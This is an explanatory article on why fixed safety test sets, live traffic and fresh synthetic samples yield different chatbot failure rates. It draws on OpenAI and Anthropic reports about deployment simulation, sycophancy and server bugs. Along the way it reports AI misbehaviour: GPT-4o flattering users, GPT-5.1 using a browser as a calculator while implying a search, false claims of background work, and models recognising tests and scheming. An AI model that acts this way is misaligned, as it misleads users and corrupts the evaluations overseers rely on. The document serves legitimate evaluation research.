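# Why fixed evaluation sets miss behaviour seen in live conversations, and what a small fresh sample can show

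## What do a fixed evaluation set, live traffic and a fresh sample each measure?

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude test each new version of their models for unwanted behaviour before release, including flattery, false claims and help with something dangerous. Often they run the new version on a collection of existing prompts and count the failures. After release, users hold millions of conversations with the model, and the same behaviour may occur far more or far less often than it did in the test. A tester may also ask another model to write a few dozen new conversations and find failures among them, even though hundreds of old test prompts had produced none.

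Such results can disagree even if no one has made an error, because a failure rate depends on both the model and the mix of situations. Old prompts, real users and newly written conversations supply different mixes.

### Sources, graders and prevalence

A fixed evaluation set, also called a frozen set or held-out set, is a collection of test prompts or conversations that its makers write or select once and reuse unchanged. Live traffic consists of real users' conversations with a deployed model. A fresh sample is a batch of newly generated or newly drawn conversations that nobody has yet used for tuning. If a language model writes the batch, that model, its instructions and its seed material are together called the generator. Some generators produce a whole conversation at once, while others include a user simulator, a language model that plays the user turn by turn with the assistant being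 tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method, deployment simulation, tried at OpenAI. The researchers took real past conversations up to and including a user's message (the prefix) and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

Even developers rarely study all of their live traffic. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and they excluded temporary chats, employee and business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. They write that their production rates best represent this filtered traffic. The mix of conversations also changes with seasons, world events and new product features, so a rate measured in live traffic describes the period it was measured in.

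A grader, either a person or, increasingly, another model, then decides whether a given response shows the behaviour. Prevalence is the share of conversations or assistant turns in a stated source that show the behaviour, and a prevalence figure means little without the source, the grader and the unit of counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because a stricter grader or a different way of provoking the model changes the rate while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues used models with fixed instructions as graders, which labelled only the last assistant turn. The researchers describe their measuring procedures as validated but possibly imperfect.

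A failure rate depends on the unit being counted. If a model fails in 1% of its replies, independently, it fails at least once in 18% of twenty-reply conversations. Kaur gives a real example of confusion over the unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports flagged responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of flagged responses. Readers can therefore work out a rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive.

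### "Held out" does not mean representative

Calling a set "held out" is a claim that nobody has used its items to train or tune the model, so a good score cannot come from memorised answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built an evaluation programme on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the items away from developers guards against memorisation, but it doesn't affect how the makers of the set chose the items.

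A fixed set can contain prompts that are new to a model without resembling live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models' refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data, so those prompts were new to Astra. The set is very different from what people typically type into ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns that its earlier models' results on it are "not representative of performance on real production traffic". *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists several concerns that researchers have raised about splitting test sets off from training data, including that the test sets may not match the conditions in which the model is meant to be used.

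Results on a fixed test set can also tell us about similar items outside the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. If the set consists of short factual questions, generalized accuracy covers short factual questions in general, but it doesn't include an hour-long conversation with a user about leaving a job.

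### The rate as a weighted sum

Suppose one sorts conversations into kinds of situation, such as factual questions, requests for advice and coding jobs. For any source of conversations, the rate to expect is the sum, over all the kinds, of the share of that kind in the source times the model's failure rate in it:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

The shares w add up to 1 and depend on the source. The failure rates f depend on the model and how the grader scores it. If the same model is tested on a different source, the shares change, and so does r unless all the failure rates are equal. The failure rate in a sample also varies around r by chance.

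Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives real figures for the formula. From a random sample of a million conversations, Anthropic picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and used an automatic grader to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The grader found it in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. Relationships therefore contribute 0.12 × 0.25, or 3 percentage points of the 9, and all other subjects contribute the remaining 6, at an average rate of about 7%. Spirituality had a higher rate, 38%, but accounted for fewer sycophantic conversations than relationships did because fewer people raised it. A tester who drew only relationship conversations from this pool would report about 25%, and one who avoided them would report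 about 7%. Situations also differ in how the user responds, and sycophancy was twice as common where the user had pushed back against Claude. Anthropic cautions that the grader may have miscategorised conversations, and its staff checked only a small subset of gradings by hand.

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix the model later receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) models evaluation queries and deployment queries as draws from two different distributions. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, study a related shift, between the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data and the prompts users send after deployment. They class it as a covariate shift, a change in the inputs. A pure covariate shift changes the w's in the formula but not the f's.

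That separation requires the model to fail equally often in a given situation whether a tester or a user put it there. Models sometimes infer that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently, so the f's differ as well. The f's can also differ when the categories are coarse, because a long advice conversation from a generator may be easier or harder for the assistant than a real one.

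### One model, three rates

In an invented example, an assistant has only two kinds of conversation. It fails in 0.1% of short factual exchanges and 10% of long advice conversations. Its live traffic is 80% short and 20% long, so its live failure rate is 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.08%, or about one conversation in 48.

The developer's fixed set has 396 short items and 4 long ones, so the expected number of failures is 396 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.10, or about 0.8. If the items are independent, the chance that the model passes all 400 is 0.999³⁹⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 44%, so zero failures is an ordinary result for this model.

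A tester then uses a generator to write 30 new conversations, all of which are long requests for advice. At a failure rate of 10%, the tester should expect 3 failures, and finds 3.

| Source | Short exchanges | Long conversations | Expected rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 80% | 20% | 2.08% | not measured |
| Fixed set of 400 | 99% | 1% | 0.2% | 0 failures |
| Fresh sample of 30 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 3 failures |

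Someone who saw only the two test results might suspect that the model had got worse between them, or that the graders disagreed. In this case the model and the grader are the same throughout. The expected rate on the fixed set is about a tenth of the live rate, the expected rate in the fresh sample is nearly five times the live rate, and no amount of care in counting would turn either into 2.08%. (How tightly such small counts pin down even their own source's rate is a matter for confidence intervals, ranges that, over repeated samples, contain the true rate a stated share of the time.)

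Long conversations make up 1% of the fixed set but 20% of live traffic, where they produce 96% of the failures. Anyone who knows the failure rate in each kind of situation, and its share of live traffic, can in principle correct the weights and recompute the overall failure rate. Reweighting would not help here, because the set has only four long conversations. A model that fails in a tenth of long conversations still passes all four 66% of the time, and an observed failure rate of zero stays zero under any weight. If the makers had split the same 400 items evenly between short and long conversations, they could have expected about 20 failures and a usable estimate for each kind.

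Without the four long items, there would be no long exchanges to reweight. Adding more short ones would not help, because even forty thousand of them would measure the 0.1% very well and the 10% not at all. Kaur makes the general point that zero harms on draws from a test distribution limit the harm rate on that distribution, but put no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two. For example, all the harm could lie in a region that the test hardly ever samples and that users hardly ever leave. That case is extreme, and a real evaluator will usually know something about how users behave, but that knowledge is the linking assumption, and the clean test result does not supply it. The fresh sample in the invented case lacks short exchanges, so it overstates the live rate.

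### What each kind of test is for

Many fixed sets were never meant to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. Williams and colleagues say conventional evaluations serve two intertwined goals: stress-testing a model in situations that are very unlikely to arise in production, and characterising misbehaviour, including how often it will occur. They propose deployment simulation as a better way to meet the second goal and still consider conventional evaluations crucial for the first.

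A fixed set works well for comparing model versions. Both models are scored on the same items with the same weights, so a difference in score comes from the models or from chance, not from a change in the questions. The grader must also stay the same. OpenAI prints earlier models' scores beside Astra's to show relative performance, but advises against comparing these scores with figures from older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed since. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work of Keller and colleagues, says that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

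When two versions are compared on the same items, the result may not hold for users. Suppose a new version of the invented assistant lowers the failure rate in short exchanges from 0.1% to 0.05% but raises it in long conversations from 10% to 15%. The expected number of failures on the fixed set stays at 0.8, while the live failure rate rises from 2.08% to 3.04%.

Fixed sets also catch regressions, which are faults that return after developers have repaired them. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods against Astra for this purpose. The prompts don't need to be typical, because the developer is checking whether a particular known weakness has come back.

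Some failures are so rare and serious that developers should test for them directly instead of waiting for users to run into them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for such risks, and says that its own replays of past conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In one targeted test for Astra, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a second target outside the assigned task. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. The 55.4% does not predict how often Sol would do this in ordinary use, and OpenAI writes that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real-world settings. Sets built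 from hard cases usually overstate the everyday failure rate, while the invented set of mostly easy questions understates it. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* concludes that whether to sample typical inputs or search for failures depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Fresh synthetic conversations can test behaviour that the fixed set does not cover. Nobody has tuned the model on them, long ones cost little to produce, and a user simulator, unlike a fixed script, can react to what the assistant has just said. OpenAI uses them to test Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, looking for problems that may emerge only over a long exchange. It describes the simulated users as realistic yet adversarial and warns, as it does for its fixed sets, that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

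A sample can be fresh without resembling real users' conversations, because "fresh" describes only when the conversations were made and what has been done with them since. A random draw from last week's live traffic would resemble them, at least for that week. Real wording alone doesn't ensure the resemblance. To check its newer models for sycophancy, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, chose those in which earlier models had behaved sycophantically, and had the new models continue from there. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately adverse.

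## Why does a set written once miss behaviours that users meet?

The invented fixed set missed most of the assistant's failures because its makers had included only four long conversations. Real sets can miss failures from the start for other reasons, such as when authors overlook a kind of failure or choose items around the faults of an older model. Sets can also get worse over time as users' habits change and developers tune new versions against the same items. A model may also behave differently in a test than with users because it detects the test.

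### Failures that no test covers

To write a test item, an author needs some idea of what could go wrong. OpenAI says of its own work that to measure a new kind of undesired behaviour, someone has to know which harm to look for and then build a new evaluation. Until then, no test item or grader covers the behaviour, so it can't lower any score.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI had run offline evaluations (tests on stored datasets) of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations focused on direct harms by malicious users, and it also tested answers on high-stakes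 subjects such as suicide and health. Expert staff talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one in real use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were favourable. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The company monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model.

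Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the failure, but nobody had written a launch test for it.

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 later that year, was new to OpenAI's list of known faults. GPT-5.1 had a browser tool for searching the web. In some conversations it used the tool as a calculator but behaved as though it had done a search, which was misleading even if the arithmetic was correct. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of all the misaligned behaviours OpenAI charted across its GPT-5-series releases.

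OpenAI's original list of deceptive behaviours comes from its GPT-5 safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds calculator hacking, labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Of the other categories Williams and colleagues track, the closest is lying about tools, which they define as misstating a tool's output or inventing results. A model that runs a real calculation and reports it correctly does neither, so a grader that followed this definition closely would probably not flag it.

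Williams and colleagues later tested whether deployment simulation would have exposed calculator hacking before release. They replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 and ran an automated audit over the new replies. The audit searches for kinds of misalignment that are not yet on the list. When it finds one, the researchers add a category and write fixed instructions for a grader, so they can count how often the behaviour occurs. They concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking in time. The old conversations only had to contain requests that would lead GPT-5.1 into the behaviour, not examples of it.

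This is a single success, with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about, and they describe it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Although they had a name and a grader for the behaviour, their replays badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it. A later audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type of misalignment, but that result covers only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. It also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times in the sample.

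### Items that an older model failed

When every version passes nearly every item, a set no longer helps developers choose between versions, and they usually replace it with a harder one. OpenAI did this with its tests for disallowed content, building the new set from production conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses. A set built this way reflects the weaknesses of the models that gave those responses, and a later model may have different ones.

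Williams and colleagues report that none of the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 produced an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts on extremist content. In production, unsafe replies of this kind made up 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates are so low that chance may account for some of the movement, but a test on which every model scores zero cannot show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

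Removing easy items creates a similar gap. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test adapted from an academic collection of jailbreaks. OpenAI filtered out the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Developers learn more about known weaknesses from the remaining items, but the test wouldn't show whether a new version had begun to fail on a discarded example.

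GPT-5.2 also improved on old failures while getting worse elsewhere. OpenAI tested it on prompts resembling the traffic that had previously drawn deceptive replies from ChatGPT, and found less deception than before. But when OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 made up answers more often than earlier models had. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict output rules, such as a demand for a single integer, which did not allow the model to say that the image was missing. A tester who used only the first group of prompts would have seen the improvement and missed the new fault.

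A score on deliberately difficult items is also hard to turn into an everyday rate. OpenAI's test for gender bias has more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. The company considers them about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten. That correction is right for GPT-5.4 only if the prompts are also ten times as difficult as normal traffic for that model.

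### What users ask changes

Even a test set that matched live traffic when it was written would gradually stop matching it. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A test set written that year earlier would contain too few of these conversations.

Seegmiller and Preum measured such changes with a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access, and kept only the opening message of each English conversation. To study change over time, they divided the data into 12 periods. They also grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, and compared nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They paired one slice of the data for training with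 another for testing, which gave 192 settings.

Their most sensitive measure of shift, MAUVE, converts texts into numerical representations of their content and compares how two collections are distributed among them. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Pairs of random samples from all the English prompts scored 0.96 on average, while prompts from different periods scored 0.54. The shifts looked much closer to the random baseline when measured by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model trained on one collection predicts the text in the other.

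Seegmiller and Preum trained 81 models from three openly available base models to find out how the shift affects performance. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on prompts from the same slice as the test prompts, and judged which reply was better.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Settings | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
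| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On average, replies lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons. This does not mean performance fell by 73%, because a reply can lose by a small margin. Both the shift in prompts and the loss rate tended to grow as the training data got older.

The table also shows that user groups differed least by MAUVE, yet the mismatched models lost almost as often there as they did across regions. The measured distance is therefore a poor guide to which kind of shift does more damage. Repetition may partly explain this, because heavy users often sent variations on the same template, and a rival trained on the same group may have learned from near copies of the test prompts. In the time settings, by contrast, the two models were trained on data from overlapping periods, which probably kept their results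 closer together.

LENS varied the training data, not the age of an evaluation set, so its loss rates don't show how misleading an old test score becomes. Its measurements of the prompts are more relevant. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to contain explicit formatting rules, while the earlier ones were more casual and exploratory. A set frozen in spring 2023 would probably have too few of the longer prompts.

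Failure rates in live traffic can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates for several GPT-5-series models. In the median category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Shifts in what people asked may have contributed, but OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

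### Long histories, tools and users' reactions

Some faults need several exchanges to develop, so they can't appear in a test item with one message and one reply. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Any one of those replies would look harmless on its own. In another conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it couldn't do the work.

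Other faults appear only when the user reacts. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the request didn't make clear whether to remove a few cells or the whole row. Without asking, the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows and provided no backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. A grader who saw only the request and the code could easily have passed the reply.

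Sheahan found these cases at OpenAI with a method that starts from users' replies and needs no list of known failures. Reasoning models read past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and look for places where the user's mood gets worse. They then judge whether something the assistant did could have caused the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

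To check the judges' findings, Sheahan compared them with what people had already noticed about different models. Without being told what to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions. More capable judges also did better on a separate test that included both harmless and problematic conversations. GPT-5 outperformed the older reasoning model o3, which outperformed o1.

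Searching for unhappy users can miss bad behaviour that users like. People may enjoy flattery, as those in the GPT-4o trial apparently did, and if a user is pleased, the judges see no drop in mood to investigate. The method also depends partly on luck. In one case the assistant had polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed the conversation because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

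A model's behaviour can depend on a user's earlier conversations as well as the current one. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update (quoted in Willison, 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI later added that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts each conversation without memory would miss those cases.

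Tools add further conditions that a test set can miss. A model working on a software project may make hundreds of tool calls, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour. Test writers can reproduce such failures if they think of them. When testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI asked it questions that required web browsing and made every browser call return an error.

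Developers have responded with longer tests. OpenAI introduced its simulated mental-health conversations before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. It checks every assistant reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests check only the last one.

It is less certain how much long conversations affect the overall failure rate. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But they started from real conversations, which already contained whatever history the user and the assistant had built up, whereas a set of isolated questions has no such history.

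### Repeated tuning on the same items

A developer who tries many versions on one set, and keeps the one with the best score, may simply be choosing a lucky version. Suppose that 50 versions of an assistant all fail on 1% of items of a certain kind, and the fixed set has 400 such items. A given version passes all 400 with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets a perfect score is

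1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰ ≈ 60%.

A developer who releases a version that passed by luck can report 0 failures in 400, even though the assistant still fails on 1% of new items of the same kind. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so a lucky pass is less likely than it would be if their failures were independent. Training on the test items, or on similar ones, produces a clean score much more reliably.

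Little published evidence shows how much this inflates safety scores. OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads through a tool, such as an email. For GPT-5.2 it used two test sets, both splits of the data it had used for training, and the model scored close to perfect on both. OpenAI acknowledges that these sets don't measure how well the model resists new attacks, and that the results overstate its robustness because testers can use only attacks they know about. Nobody can say how large the overstatement is without a comparable score on unfamiliar attacks.

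The GPT-4o update had a related problem. It added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the new version partly by the same kind of ratings in an A/B test. A favourable result was therefore weak evidence that the update was good for users, since the model had been trained to earn such ratings.

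### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from production conversations, replays of past conversations, and existing tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and alignment. The alignment tests check whether a model schemes or cheats. They then asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation.

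This detector labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts in every category of test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations. The detector relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in production mostly involved users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

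The detector was answering a direct question, so its success shows that the cues exist, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed them while working. To study that, the researchers had other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in production. The monitors found no such statements in the capability tests, even though the detector had recognised those almost perfectly. They also found metagaming, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, in 62–76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of production conversations.

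A model's recognition that it is being tested can change the result. The monitors judged that awareness and metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply, and the model's rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautions that improved recognition of tests may have confounded this result. If so, some of the improvement would not carry over to real use.

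The 99% recognition rate may not apply to other fixed sets. None of the tests Williams and colleagues used consisted of everyday chat questions, and a short factual question may look the same whether a tester or a user typed it. OpenAI also says many of its own evaluations use production prompts and don't have this problem.

A model can also recognise newly written conversations as tests. OpenAI says that synthetic data may contain obvious test cues, and that two of the coding tests the detector recognised almost every time consist mainly of synthetic examples. In the invented case, the assistant may have recognised some of the 30 fresh conversations as tests. If that made it more careful, the 3 failures would understate how often it fails with real users in the same situations.

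### Faults in the servers

The developers could have found GPT-4o's sycophancy or GPT-5.1's calculator hacking by testing the models themselves on suitable conversations. A live service can also go wrong on requests that the model normally handles well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025.

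On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

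The other two bugs came from changes in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Its effects depended partly on which operations had run beforehand, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

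Anthropic normally checks its service with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and its engineers spot-check changes and release them to small groups first. The evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not easily distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation, which uncovered the bugs. Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to the affected conversations.

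In the failure-rate formula, a serving fault can leave the weights, w, unchanged but raise the failure rates, f, for requests that reach a faulty server. Even a perfectly representative set of prompts would not have exposed Claude's routing bug if Anthropic had run the prompts only on correctly configured servers.

Running a fixed set through the live service helps, but a small set may miss a fault that affects few requests. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, only about 3 of the invented set's 400 prompts would be affected, and the model might answer those acceptably anyway. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

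## How well do fixed tests and replayed conversations predict failure rates in use?

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after it had reached users, and complaints led Anthropic to find bugs in its servers. Single cases like these show that tests miss things, but not how much test results usually differ from failure rates in use. A developer can measure that only by committing to a forecast, releasing the model and counting the failures.

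Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation, their method of replaying old conversations, on three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They compared it with one of OpenAI's fixed tests and with the assumption that a new model will fail as often as the one before it. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the fixed test did, but its forecasts of failure rates were no better overall than assuming no change.

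### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Every eligible message is equally likely to be chosen, so a conversation with twenty eligible messages is twenty times as likely to supply one as a conversation with a single eligible message. The prefix is the conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply in a setting as close to the live service as possible.

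The researchers then use the automated audit to search these replies for misbehaviour that isn't already on their list, and they stop changing the graders' instructions. For each behaviour, the forecast is the share of replies that its grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on real replies from the new model.

In the paper, r(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers prefixes taken from conversations with model Y. The series under study is OpenAI's Thinking models, which had no GPT-5.3 version, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2).

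In the invented example, four of the fixed set's 400 items were long conversations. A random sample of 400 conversations from the assistant's live traffic would have included about 80 long ones, and sampling by message instead of by conversation would have included more.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. GPT-5 did all the grading, and for the deceptive behaviours it could read the graded model's chain of thought.

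### The two rivals

The fixed test is Challenging Prompts, a set that OpenAI built from its earlier models' failures and uses in its safety reports and launch decisions. The researchers compared the old and new models' scores on it to forecast the direction of change in use. If the new model failed more often, they forecast that the behaviour would become more common.

To forecast a rate they needed a conversion, because a model may fail 20% of hard prompts and 0.05% of ordinary ones. For each category they fitted the line

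log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the fixed test and q is its failure rate in production. They had three earlier models with which to estimate two unknowns, so the line for any one category is loosely determined. The fixed test covers nine of the 20 categories.

The other competing method uses no test. It predicts that the next model will have the same failure rate that was measured for the previous one.

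The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered hypotheses and forecasts on 6 March 2026, before they had any production data. After the release they made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 forecasts that the paper scores were therefore blind to the results, but some of the work behind them was done after the release. OpenAI's announcement calls them pre-registered without this qualification.

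### Predicting the direction of change

Both methods made forecasts for nine categories in each of three releases, for a total of 27 cases. Williams and colleagues report the first two rows below, and the other rows follow from their case-by-case results.

| Cases | Number | Replay right | Fixed test right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Production rate changed at least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
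| The same, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Replay did clearly better than the fixed test where failure rates changed a lot. Most of the gap comes from extremism, where the fixed test gave every model the same score and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. This is fair for a test meant to warn of changes, but where both methods made a prediction, replay's lead was narrower, at 9 to 7.

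For GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, the fixed test and replay did equally well at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Replay was right on all four large changes and the fixed test on two, but the fixed test correctly predicted small rises in harassment and sexual content where replay predicted falls. Replay predicted the wrong direction for sexual content in all three releases. Its only miss on a large change was with GPT-5.2, when the sexual content rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies after both methods had predicted a fall.

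Replay also gives forecasts where the fixed test gives none. Across all 20 categories, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5×.

The fixed test's scores have changed between reports. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4, published in March, GPT-5.2 fails 2.1% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 fails 5.7%, so the test correctly predicted a rise in the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, gives 7.3% for GPT-5.2 and still 5.7% for GPT-5.4, which would have predicted a fall. The same reversal occurs for sexual content involving minors. With the April scores, the fixed test would have been right in five of the nine GPT-5.4 cases instead of seven. OpenAI says that it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models and that its evaluations vary somewhat from run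 to run.

### Predicting the rate

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 appear below, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 measured | Replay forecast | Fixed-test forecast | GPT-5.4 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
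| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports that its replay forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and measured rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a log scale.

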